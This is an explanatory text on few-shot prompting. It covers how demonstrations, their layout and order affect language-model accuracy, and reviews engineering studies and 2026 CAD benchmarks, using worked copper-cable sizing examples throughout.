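A demonstration's solution can be correct and still make the model's next answer worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by editing the problem in a demonstration while keeping its answer correct. In film reviews, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and switched the label from positive to negative. In logic puzzles, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, and in arithmetic problems, they added irrelevant numbers. They left the target problems unchanged.

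The table gives the percentage of reviews that five models classified correctly after 32 demonstrations, averaged over 100 random runs. In the last column, neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the reviews.

| Model | No demonstrations | All original | Half edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
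| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

When every review was edited, Llama 2 7B scored barely above chance, almost 40 points lower than with no demonstrations. Neutral facts did less harm than correctly labelled reviews. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited reviews made reversal look like part of the task, so the models reversed ordinary reviews too.

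They describe the effect with weights. If the model gives demonstration i the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then the influence of the edited demonstrations is the sum of their weights:

m = Σ wᵢ over the edited demonstrations

With 8 of 32 demonstrations edited and all weights equal, m is 25%. If each edited demonstration counts three times as much as an original, m is 24 / (24 + 24), or 50%. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a way to think about the effect, not as a description of what happens inside the model.

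Editing the demonstrations had much less effect on larger, more recent models. On the hardest logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% when Qiu and colleagues edited all eight demonstrations, while Qwen3.5 27B went from 87.1% to 86.6%. So an odd but correct demonstration is probably less of a risk with a strong current model than with a small one running on a workshop computer. Qiu and colleagues tested only models with public weights, and switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning mode where they could.

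They define a demonstration's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a negative value means the demonstration does harm. Either user can measure this in practice. Someone with five demonstrations and a set of test problems can run the full prompt once, then run it five more times, leaving out a different demonstration each time. A difference of one or two errors means little, as in the comparison of few-shot and zero-shot prompts.

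When this happens, the model's answer accounts for a complication that the target problem doesn't have. For example, if all the solved cable problems concern bundled cables, which run hotter and need lower ratings, the model may also reduce the rating of a cable installed on its own.

### Covering the different outcomes

Demonstrations whose answers are too similar can also mislead a model, because it tends to repeat answers from the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on facts such as a person's birthplace in *Calibrate Before Use*, with four solved examples in the prompt. The 2.7-billion-weight version gave one of the four examples' answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. On a task with fourteen categories, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that drops of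 this kind arose because the model kept repeating the example's category.

GPT-3 was also biased towards words that were common in its training text. In the fourteen-category task, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the categories were equally frequent. A model might similarly be biased towards the most common household cable sizes.

Zhao and colleagues measured such habits by putting "N/A" in place of the target. After one positive and one negative film review, the model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, whereas an unbiased answer would be 50%. They corrected the bias by dividing each option's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review rated 60% positive then gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

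This method requires access to the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't suit tasks where the answer is a page of instructions. But a blank test still works as a quick check. If the target says a 230 V appliance needs a cable and gives no current, the correct output is a request for the current. If the model outputs "4 mm²", the size came from the demonstrations or from training.

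The demonstrations should therefore reach different answers through different reasoning. In the weak cable prompt, current alone gives the right size both times. If the oven were 30 m away instead of 12 m, length would decide the size, because the 4 mm² cable would lose 7.6 V and fail the 3% limit, and the oven would need 6 mm².

### How much to write

Huang and colleagues also measured what a model loses when it keeps its reasoning short. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B when it writes out full steps and when it is told to keep each step to a very short draft. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

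| Task | Full steps: correct | Full steps: tokens | Short drafts: correct | Short drafts: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.6% | 293 | 64.8% | 46 |
| Competition mathematics | 75.0% | 579 | 14.8% | 145 |
| Common sense | 80.0% | 286 | 82.5% | 8 |
| Logic | 51.9% | 472 | 49.8% | 27 |

Brevity barely lowered scores on common-sense questions but lowered them a great deal on calculation. A larger, 32-billion-weight version of the model also lost 26 points on competition mathematics. Sizing a cable is a calculation, so a demonstration that consists only of "4 mm²" sets the wrong example. A reasoning model may do the calculation anyway before it answers, but if it prints only a size, the installer can't tell whether it accounted for the cable's length.

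The better version of the cable prompt writes everything out:

> **Data:** Current ratings: 1.5 mm², 15 A; 2.5 mm², 20 A; 4 mm², 27 A; 6 mm², 34 A; 10 mm², 46 A; 16 mm², 61 A. Resistivity of warm copper: 0.021 Ω·mm²/m. Largest allowed voltage drop: 3% of the supply voltage. Drop = 2 × length × current × resistivity / area.
>
> **Problem:** A 230 V heater draws 13 A through a 10 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?
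> **Solution:** Assumptions: two-wire supply; one cable in open air at up to 30 °C; breaker rated no higher than the cable.
> 1. Current: the smallest size rated for 13 A is 1.5 mm² (15 A).
> 2. Drop: 2 × 10 m × 13 A × 0.021 Ω·mm²/m / 1.5 mm² = 3.6 V.
> 3. Check: the limit is 0.03 × 230 V = 6.9 V, so 1.5 mm² passes.
>
> Answer: 1.5 mm².
> Limits: for a three-phase supply, bundled cables or a hotter room, stop and ask an electrician.
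>
> **Problem:** A 230 V oven draws 24 A through a 30 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?
> **Solution:** Assumptions: two-wire supply; one cable in open air at up to 30 °C; breaker rated no higher than the cable.
> 1. Current: the smallest size rated for 24 A is 4 mm² (27 A).
> 2. Drop: 2 × 30 m × 24 A × 0.021 Ω·mm²/m / 4 mm² = 7.6 V.
> 3. Check: the limit is 0.03 × 230 V = 6.9 V, so 4 mm² fails. The next size, 6 mm², gives 5.0 V and passes.
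>
> Answer: 6 mm².
> Limits: for a three-phase supply, bundled cables or a hotter room, stop and ask an electrician.
>
> **Problem:** A 12 V pump draws 10 A through a 10 m cable. Which copper cable does it need?
> **Solution:**

The ratings are still invented, and a real prompt needs ratings from the wiring standard that applies to the installation. The formula appears in both the data and the worked steps, so the model doesn't have to infer it from two sets of numbers. The calculation now uses the supply voltage, and the "Limits" line gives the model a way to stop when the method doesn't cover a case. A reader can compare the answer's stated assumptions with the actual job, which the weak version makes impossible.

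Older work on GPT-3 supports writing requirements as separate, concrete lines. In *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) rewrote the instructions for twelve language tasks. They broke long paragraphs into lists, turned prohibitions into positive statements, split complicated tasks into smaller ones and stated what form the output should take. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the average score rose from 44 to 58 on a measure of how closely the output's wording matches a reference answer. That measure doesn't test whether an instruction is safe to follow, and current models handle long paragraphs far better than GPT-3 did. Lists are still useful because they are also easier for the user to check.

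### Layout

Small changes in layout once had large effects on accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering style, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Llama 2 13B, was 76. More demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

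No layout was best in general, because one that suited one model often did poorly with another. This also makes comparisons between models unreliable. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the other model ahead by at least two points. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how much layout matters today.

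A consistent layout has no drawbacks, so every demonstration should use the same labels, units and place for the answer, and the target problem should match. If one solution gives an area in mm² and another gives a diameter, the model may give either, and an installer could mistake one for the other. Other signs of a layout problem are missing units, a final answer buried in a sentence, and correct steps with no final answer. When these appear, it is worth trying another layout before replacing the demonstrations. The answers in the demonstrations should also be ones the user can act on, such as stock cable sizes.

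### Order

The order of the demonstrations could matter even more. Zhao and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% just by rearranging the four film reviews in its prompt. They traced much of the difference to a bias toward answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model answered "negative" almost 90% of the time.

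*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found no order of demonstrations that worked well everywhere. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with a smaller version. Across all 24 orders of four demonstrations, the ranking for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ranking for the full model. With most of the bad orders, the model gave the same answer for nearly every target.

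Order still affects more recent models, though apparently less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on fifteen models and several tasks. On average, reordering a set gave scores a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, and changing the set while keeping the same ordering rule gave 2.3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten orders would score about six points higher than the worst. On mathematics problems that needed a written solution, the choice of demonstrations mattered 46% more than their order.

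Li and colleagues tested only one commercial model that was current-generation at the time, GPT-5 Nano, a small member of the GPT-5 family. Order mattered slightly more than selection for this model (2.3 points against 2.0). They did not test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order by testing many orders on problems with known answers. This is impractical for most engineering work, because testing 64 orders on 250 problems requires 16,000 answers. An order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another. This is less surprising given that they defined each order relative to an alphabetical list, so the same order put quite different problems first and last.

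People often suggest putting the most relevant demonstration last, and Zhao and colleagues' results on recency seem to support this. Qiu and colleagues' results are mixed. When they edited 24 of the 32 reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 77.6% with the edited reviews at the end and 81.1% with them at the beginning. Llama 3.1 8B did better with them at the end (97.1%) than at the beginning (83.4%).

The position of the request may matter more in a long prompt. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 37.2% accurate when the task came before about 32,000 tokens of questions and answers from other fields. When the prompt repeated the task, accuracy was 52.5%, about the same as without the added text. In a long set of demonstrations, the full target problem, with its limits and units, should therefore follow the last solution, even if it already appears at the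 top.

For a prompt with two to five demonstrations, it is sensible to avoid grouping similar answers and to run the target problem twice, with the demonstrations in a different order each time. If one order gives 4 mm² and the other gives 6 mm², the installer has to work out the cable size independently.

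## What such prompts have produced in engineering studies

The battery and cable prompts are for calculations with one correct answer. Most engineering studies have asked language models for less definite outputs, such as design ideas, specifications or instructions. A design idea describes what to make, such as a shelf that folds flat against the wall. A specification fixes its properties: 18 mm plywood, 800 × 250 mm, on two brackets that each hold 40 kg. Instructions give the steps for making it, such as marking the wall, drilling pilot holes and screwing on the brackets. Success with one is weak evidence of success with the others, because an attractive idea may be impossible to build and a correct specification doesn't give the order of the steps.

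### Ideas from fine-tuning and from few-shot prompts

In *Generative Pre-Trained Transformer for Design Concept Generation*, Zhu and Luo (2021) tried two ways of generating design ideas. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, on about 16,000 descriptions of products and concepts from the Red Dot design awards. Many of these descriptions state a problem and then a solution, so the fine-tuned model would continue a new problem statement with a solution. The prompt needed only a product category and the problem.

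One problem was that the many wires in electrocardiograph (ECG) tests take up doctors' time and distress children. One continuation proposed a simple hand-held sensor. Another described a device that shines infrared light at the patient's face and helps the doctor find "the hygienic needle" after a failed test.

Zhu and Luo also wanted to generate ideas by analogy, but had too few examples to fine-tune a model, so they gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt. Each of its five demonstrations applied one thing to another, such as an accordion to a computer mouse or a folding chair to a wheelchair. Asked to apply origami to a drone, GPT-3 described a drone that folds itself up after landing. The demonstrations showed what kind of reasoning to use, and the knowledge of origami and drones was already in the model. When they asked for a pair that was already in the demonstrations, GPT-3 tended to repeat the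 demonstrated idea unless they raised the settings that penalise repetition.

Zhu and Luo say they picked the published ideas from a pool of low-quality results, so these ideas make both methods look better than they are.

In *Generative Transformers for Design Concept Generation*, Zhu and Luo (2022) compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on the same task, inventing rolling toys that borrow from another field. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 for each field on 20,000 patent titles, and gave GPT-3 ten titles from the same field as demonstrations. Each model wrote 500 ideas per field. With agriculture as the source, 41% of GPT-2's ideas and 67% of GPT-3's were unique. With lighting, the figures were 70% and 84%. Zhu and Luo still preferred fine-tuning for highly specialised fields with plenty of data, because GPT-2 drew more on the patents while GPT-3 relied mostly on general knowledge.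 GPT-3 was also newer and larger than GPT-2, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the method rather than the model.

In the 2022 study, Zhu and Luo returned to the ECG problem and generated 500 ideas for each of three prompts. One idea was a wireless device that fits children's clothing and into which the user inserts the child's birthday cake. They scored the ECG ideas by computing the distance between their words and those of a reference text, such as an encyclopedia's introduction to ECGs. By their own account, the measure ignores grammar and logic, so an irrelevant detail like the birthday cake can only make an idea look more novel. Their abstract mentions human evaluation, but the results consist of computed scores and their own comments, and they list evaluation by people as future work.

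### GPT-3 and GPT-4 against crowdworkers

Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023) used independent ratings in *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 twelve design problems, including a milk frother, a measuring cup for the blind and a device for reaching a book on a high shelf. For each problem, they asked it for 100 solutions and compared them with 100 that an earlier study had collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

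GPT-3 wrote very brief solutions with little detail when the request ended in a full stop. The solutions were closer in length to the crowdworkers' without the full stop, so Ma and colleagues removed it from every prompt. They don't explain the effect, but it is consistent with the sensitivity to small formatting changes that Sclar and colleagues measured in other models of the time.

Two specialists in design theory rated 600 solutions to three of the problems for feasibility, usefulness and novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-3's solutions were more feasible and useful on average, and the crowdworkers' were more novel. These ratings need some caution, since the specialists' agreement was only fair on most measures, and Ma and colleagues chose the three problems because they drew longer answers. Some of the crowdworkers' high novelty scores may also have come from answers that didn't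 address the problem. One worker, asked for a new way to measure time, described a zip line for keeping a dog in the yard, which scored 2 for novelty and 0 for feasibility and usefulness.

For all twelve problems, Ma and colleagues also converted each solution into a point in space, with similar solutions close together, and computed two measures from these points. Similarity is how close the crowd's solutions were to the nearest ones from GPT-3, and a score of 1 means that GPT-3 reproduced every crowd solution. Spread is the volume a set of solutions takes up.

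| Source of the ideas | Similarity to the crowd | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | – | 0.294 |
| GPT-3, plain request | 0.748 | 0.259 |
| GPT-3, request for "unique" solutions | 0.746 | 0.266 |
| GPT-3, request for "diverse" solutions | 0.779 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, request for "novel" solutions | 0.775 | 0.186 |
| GPT-3, request with one crowd solution | 0.804 | 0.200 |

Ma and colleagues call the last prompt few-shot, although it contained only one demonstration. That solution made GPT-3's ideas more like the crowd's but also more like each other, with the spread shrinking on nine of the twelve problems. Asking for "novel" ideas reduced the average spread even further, because GPT-3 repeated the same solutions with small changes in the description. A demonstration is useful for someone who wants a procedure in a fixed layout because the output tends to resemble it, but that same tendency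 limits the variety needed for brainstorming.

The group repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and more kinds of prompt in *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions* (Ma, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), collecting 4,000 ideas for five of the problems. Their few-shot prompt included three randomly chosen crowd solutions and a note that GPT-4 didn't have to mimic them. The crowd's ideas were more diverse on average, whatever the prompt.

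The most diverse ideas from GPT-4 came from a prompt without demonstrations. Ma and colleagues first asked for 50 ideas, then asked GPT-4 to expand each one with more detail and its underlying reasoning and assumptions. Since the second request didn't ask for different ideas, some of the measured gain may come from the longer text. Telling GPT-4 that it was an expert at "far-fetched design ideas" also helped considerably. All of these scores are computed, and nobody rated whether the more diverse ideas would work. Both models are also several generations old, so the results don't show whether today's models still produce less varied ideas than a crowd.

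### Part lists

In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) went much further, fabricating a cabinet and a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) with GPT-4's help. They used the version available in ChatGPT between May and July 2023. In the examples below, they gave GPT-4 a plain request without any solved problems, then corrected its answers in conversation.

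GPT-4 correctly identified the kinds of parts a quadcopter needs and suggested sensible ranges for quantities such as battery current. It did much worse when Makatura and colleagues asked for exact products. A list of ten parts contained four major errors: two parts that the named manufacturer didn't make, a circuit board already included with another item, and a "transmitter and receiver" that was only a transmitter. The researchers corrected these errors before ordering.

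GPT-4 showed the same pattern with a home carbonation system. It described the regulator, hose, fittings and relief valve well enough to identify nearly all of them in a supplier's catalogue, but only one of its five part numbers was right. For shelf brackets, it gave one pair a load limit of 1,000 pounds when the real limit was 300. It understated the strength of another pair, which is a much less dangerous mistake.

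GPT-4 had to recall or invent part numbers here, but a current assistant with web access can look them up. The load rating still needs to be checked against the manufacturer's data because the shelf will have to hold weight.

### Five prompting methods for 3D printing

Few-shot prompting did best on a specification in one small comparison. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Prompt Engineering for Additive Manufacturing (AM)* (Surovi and Witherell, 2024) tested five prompting methods on GPT-4 Turbo for additive manufacturing, the industrial name for 3D printing. The study gave the model two tasks and recorded one response to each prompt.

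The first task was to choose the torch speed and wire feed speed for printing stainless steel. In this printing process, an electric arc melts a metal wire while the torch moves along the part. Surovi and Witherell took their reference ranges, 7 to 15 mm/s for the torch and 4 to 6 m/min for the wire, from a single earlier paper. The demonstrations in the few-shot prompt gave both speeds for two other metals, bronze and the nickel alloy Inconel.

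The second task was to model a 40 mm cube with a round, a square and a triangular hole through it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote code for OpenSCAD, a program that builds 3D shapes from text commands. The researchers ran the code and measured the resulting shape in other software.

| Method | Addition to the request | Printing settings | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | Neither close | Complete, but not an exact match |
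| Few-shot | Settings for two other metals | Both close | Not tried |
| Chain of thought | A sentence asking for reasoning in steps | Neither close | Matched |
| ReAct | Reasoning before each action, with a general-knowledge tool | Torch speed close | Triangular hole slightly off in size and position |
| Directional stimulus | A hint | Wire speed close | Close, but not an exact match |

The results make sense for the two tasks. Building the cube means working out where each hole goes, and written reasoning can help with that. Suitable torch speeds come from experiments, which the model can't repeat by reasoning, so values for similar metals are more useful. Surovi and Witherell left few-shot prompting out of the cube task because they expected examples to add to its complexity. They also write that every method beat zero-shot on the settings, but they report that chain of thought, like zero-shot,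 missed both values.

The few-shot success could be luck, since each prompt had only one response. The model may also have given numbers near the ones in its prompt without accounting for the change of metal. A metal whose settings differ widely from those for Inconel and bronze would be a better test.

Falling within both ranges is also a loose standard. At a wire feed of 4 m/min and a torch speed of 15 mm/s, the machine melts 4.4 mm of wire per millimetre of track. At 6 m/min and 7 mm/s, it melts 14.3 mm, more than three times as much. Surovi and Witherell report no printing, so nobody knows whether the suggested pair would make a sound part. An operator would also need the wire diameter, arc current and shielding gas before starting.

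### Instructions for a machine

Makatura and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write G-code, the long list of movement commands that drives a 3D printer, directly from a description of a shape, but it failed to write complete code. They then had GPT-4 write a short Python program that created the shape, and used slic3r, an established program for preparing prints, to turn the shape into G-code. This approach still makes sense for any output that runs to thousands of lines and that a conventional program can calculate exactly.

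The researchers gave GPT-4 the code for the cabinet's 3D design and asked for files to guide a laser cutter. GPT-4 correctly identified the cabinet as a set of flat boards: top, bottom, shelf, sides and back. But it confused the cabinet's depth with the thickness of the boards, which made the sides far too thin. It also mixed up height and width, so the back boards came out too short, and it put holes in the wrong places. After a person pointed out the errors and proposed solutions, GPT-4 produced correct files, which human experts verified.

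In another test, the model first misread some of a part's features and wrongly flagged the bolt holes as a problem. It then changed the part so that a milling machine could make it, thickening a wall from 0.02 to 0.04 inches.

The finished cabinet is stronger evidence than any rating of the text, but only of what GPT-4 can do with people who can recognise a bad cutting file. Laser-cutting the first version would have wasted the wood.

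### Computer-aided design in 2026

GPT-4's errors with the cabinet were mostly in dimension and position, and current benchmarks measure such errors in detail. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) set 100 tasks in computer-aided design (CAD). Each system had to build a mechanical part in FreeCAD, a free design program, and save it in an editable form with its dimensions and modelling steps intact. The models worked inside agents, programs that let a model write files, run code and correct its mistakes. The results, dated 24 September 2026, cover 13 combinations of model and agent.

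| Task | Number | Best system | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a description | 30 | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 55.48% |
| Build a part from a description, then an edited version | 30 | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 44.37% |
| Build a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 84.66% |
| All tasks | 100 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 61.03% |

Chen and colleagues list descriptions, dimensions, edit requests and drawings as inputs for these tasks, but no solved problems. The scores are therefore closer to zero-shot results, although an agent that can run its code and see an error gets information that a single prompt doesn't provide. The scores don't show whether adding a few solved parts to the prompt would help.

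A score of 61% doesn't mean that 61% of the parts were right. A program gives each part a geometry score g, for how closely the shape matches a reference model, and a specification score s, for how many of the required dimensions it can confirm. Both run from 0 to 1, and for a single part they combine as

score = 2gs / (g + s)

If either is zero, the part scores zero. When a specification has ten or more dimensions, each one that is wrong or that the program can't measure lowers s by 0.1, so ten failures reduce it to zero.

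A high average is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one part, as two of the parts show. A flat plate with triangular openings had 86 required dimensions. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code failed 12 of them and scored zero, while Fable 5.1 scored 0.999. On a connector, Fable 5.1 got all 44 dimensions right, but its geometry score was only 0.265, for a total of 0.419. Opus 5, an older model that had scored zero on the plate, scored a perfect 1.000 on the connector.

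At least one system got a perfect score on 15 of the 100 tasks. The number of correct parts may be higher, since the geometry score can penalise a correct shape if the model divided its surface differently from the reference. 30% of all attempts scored zero, and every system failed five of the tasks that required an edited version.

Recent progress has been mostly on drawings. In Claude Code, Opus 5 scored 62.64% on drawings and Opus 5.5 scored 84.66%, a gain of 22.02 points, compared with 1.39 points on written descriptions. The two groups contain different parts, so these scores are not evidence that a drawing makes a better prompt than a description.

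Scores also depend on the agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31.10% on drawings in one agent and 17.45% in another. The order of the top systems is uncertain because each system tried each task once and the leaders are only a few points apart. Running all 100 tasks with GPT-6 Astra cost $318 and took an average of 14 minutes per task.

Software measured these parts, but nobody manufactured them or tested them under load. Chen and colleagues say their checks do not certify that a part is ready for manufacture. A CAD model is a specification, even when a script of ordered commands produced it, so a workshop still has to choose the material, the machine and the order of the cuts.

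*BenchCAD* (2026) includes a control in which models receive black images instead of views of the part. Like the blank test for the cable prompt, it measures how much models can score without seeing the input. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) has models turn text into mechanical simulations and compares the numerical results with known ones. It reports that, among models with public weights, larger and newer ones still perform better.

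CAD-bench, a set of 17 tasks that Chen and colleagues describe alongside their own, comes closest to testing whether a design works. Its tasks include gear trains and threaded parts that must fit together. It also simulates the motion of rigid parts, which can reveal gears that have the right dimensions but don't turn together.

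## When the new problem differs from the solved ones or from the training text

Suppose that every solved problem in a prompt concerns a 230 V appliance on a short cable, and every solution picks the smallest copper size rated for the current. The target problem is a 12 V pump that draws 5 A and stands 20 m from its battery. A model that copies the rule will write something like this:

> 1. Current: the pump draws 5 A.
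> 2. Size: the smallest cable rated for 5 A is 1.5 mm² (15 A).
> 3. Run 20 m of two-core 1.5 mm² cable from the battery to the pump and fit a fuse of 15 A or less.
>
> Answer: 1.5 mm².

The steps are in order, the units are right and the cable will not overheat. The pump will still run badly, because the solution ignores the voltage lost along the way. The current flows out and back, through 40 m of conductor. Copper at room temperature has a resistivity of 0.0175 Ω·mm²/m, so

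Resistance = 40 × 0.0175 / 1.5 = 0.467 Ω

Voltage lost = 5 × 0.467 = 2.33 V

On a 230 V supply that is 1%, which nobody would notice. On a 12 V supply it is 19%. Keeping the loss to 3%, or 0.36 V, takes

Area = 40 × 5 × 0.0175 / 0.36 = 9.7 mm²

The pump therefore needs the 10 mm² cable, with more than six times as much copper as the model's answer.

One low-voltage demonstration can fix the prompt. A 12 V lamp that draws 3 A at a distance of 10 m would lose 0.70 V on 1.5 mm² wire, which is over the 3% limit. The solution therefore has to move up to 4 mm², where the loss is 0.26 V. It needs to show this calculation, because from the answer alone the model could infer the rule "use 4 mm² at 12 V" or "at 12 V, go up two sizes". Either rule would give 4 mm² for the pump, and the pump would then lose 7% of its voltage. Alternatively, the prompt can include an instruction to check, after choosing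 a size by current, that the voltage drop is at most 3% of the supply voltage.

A current reasoning model may well calculate the drop without either repair, because manuals for boats, caravans and solar panels contain many such calculations. A user has less reason to expect this when the missing consideration is more obscure.

### Two gaps and two kinds of shift

The pump differs from the solved problems but not from the training text, so it has a demonstration gap, which is a difference between the target problem and the demonstrations. There can also be a training gap, which is a difference between the whole prompt and the text the model learned from. For example, if a manufacturer has its own cable types and rating rules, the demonstrations in a prompt about them may match the target perfectly but resemble nothing in the training text. Another demonstration can close a demonstration gap,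 but it helps with a training gap only if the model can learn the rule from the prompt.

Whether the pump is an input shift or a task shift depends on how the rule is stated. If the rule is "smallest size rated for the current", the pump needs a different rule, so it is a task shift. If the rule is "smallest size that passes both the current rating and the voltage check", the 230 V solutions already followed it, though the voltage check never changed an answer. The pump is then an input shift, because only its voltage lies outside the earlier range. The model is given the worked steps but not the installer's intentions, so writing the voltage check into the 230 V solutions turns the task shift into an input shift, even before anyone adds a low-voltage example. A cable hung between two buildings would remain a task shift because it must also bear its own weight and the wind.

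Input shift can cause errors too. If the pump's cable runs through a hot engine room, where the copper's resistivity is 0.021 instead of 0.0175, the required area rises from 9.7 to 11.7 mm². The 10 mm² cable is then too small, and the next size is 16 mm².

### Numbers outside the training range

To isolate input shift, Naim, Bolte and Asher trained small transformers from scratch to continue lists of numbers (*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each list gave points on a curve, as x₁, g(x₁), x₂, g(x₂) and so on, followed by a last x for which the model had to predict g(x). The curves were polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with a separate model for each degree. During training, the inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The researchers then tested the models on a wider range of coefficients. The points in each prompt still determined the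 curve exactly, so ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a curve, had no error at any range. The wider range took the curves outside the training data, but the solved points and the target in each prompt still came from the same curve.

The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines. Kernel ridge regression is another standard statistical method. The last column, which is derived from the set-up, gives the error of a program that always answers zero.

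| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.000022 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.000094 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.00021 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.00067 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 44.4 |

Larger coefficients make larger answers, so some growth in the error is natural. But the transformer's error also grew relative to the error from always predicting zero, from almost nothing to 16% at three times the training range and 61% at ten times. Longer training, a wider training range and rescaling the numbers in each prompt changed the size of the errors but not the pattern.

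Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two parts of the architecture. One is the final normalization, which rescales the model's internal state to a standard size just before the output layer. This keeps the model's predictions within fixed limits, however extreme the input, while a sloping line eventually passes any limit. To test whether the model would calculate correctly without these limits, they trained one without the final normalization. Its error at ten times the training range was 35.98, worse than that of the model with normalization.

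The other part is attention. An attention head gives each position j in the prompt a score zⱼ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵣ), summed over all positions r

If the highest of n attention scores leads every other by at least Δ, its weight is at least 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)). With 20 positions, this minimum is 5% for Δ = 0, 28% for Δ = 2 and 89% for Δ = 5, so a modest lead can leave the other positions with almost no weight. Naim and colleagues kept the solved points fixed and moved only the last x outside the training range. The lead grew, and the effective number of positions in use, 1 / Σaⱼ², fell to about 1.8 in the first layer when x could be up to nine times its normal size. The model then based its answer on a small part of the prompt in the cases where the whole prompt mattered most. Yet making the attention weights more even, before or after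 training, did not repair the predictions, so the two mechanisms seem to contribute to the failure without fully explaining it.

These models had 12 layers and took only numbers as input, so the results only partly apply to language models. Naim and colleagues argue that a larger model would still have the ceiling if it computes its predictions from a normalized state. That is true of a model that outputs a quantity directly. But a language model outputs probabilities for tokens and writes 600 Ah as digits, so a ceiling on its internal values does not limit the numbers in its instructions. It can also write down the formula and calculate step by step. Concentrated attention could affect a language model more directly, but the study did not test one.

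### How varied the training tasks have to be

Another experiment suggests that a training gap matters less when the training tasks are varied enough. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a task is a rule that multiplies each of ten numbers by a weight and adds the results. The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the angle between two directions measures how similar the rules are. At 0° the rules are the same, at 90° they are unrelated, and at 180° every weight has the opposite sign.

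Goddard and colleagues trained twelve small transformers from scratch. Each learned from rules within a set angle of one reference direction, and that angle ranged from 15° to 180° across the models. Each prompt gave 50 examples of one rule. Models trained with an angle below about 120° did well only on rules within that angle, while models trained with a larger angle did well on all rules, including those almost opposite to the reference direction. The threshold was about 135° when the data were noisy, but it stayed at about 120° whether the transformer had two layers or ten.

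This is only partly encouraging, because a region of 120° contains about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. The models had to train on most of the range of possible rules before they could handle the rest. That proportion can't be the whole explanation, though, since the threshold was the same in three dimensions, where the region contains 75% of directions. The number of different rules in training also mattered, and models that had seen too few failed on new rules even within the region they were trained on.

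Narrow training had one advantage. When a prompt contained few examples, the specialized models predicted better than least squares on rules from their own region, because their training had already biased them toward roughly the right weights. The same bias made their predictions worse on rules from other regions. Cables may be similar, in that a strong bias toward household wiring would help with the tenth oven but cause errors on the first 12 V pump.

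The widely trained models also did better than the Bayesian formula from the manual-or-thread example allows. Every rule outside the training region had a prior probability of zero, so a perfect Bayesian predictor could only have chosen the nearest rule inside the region.

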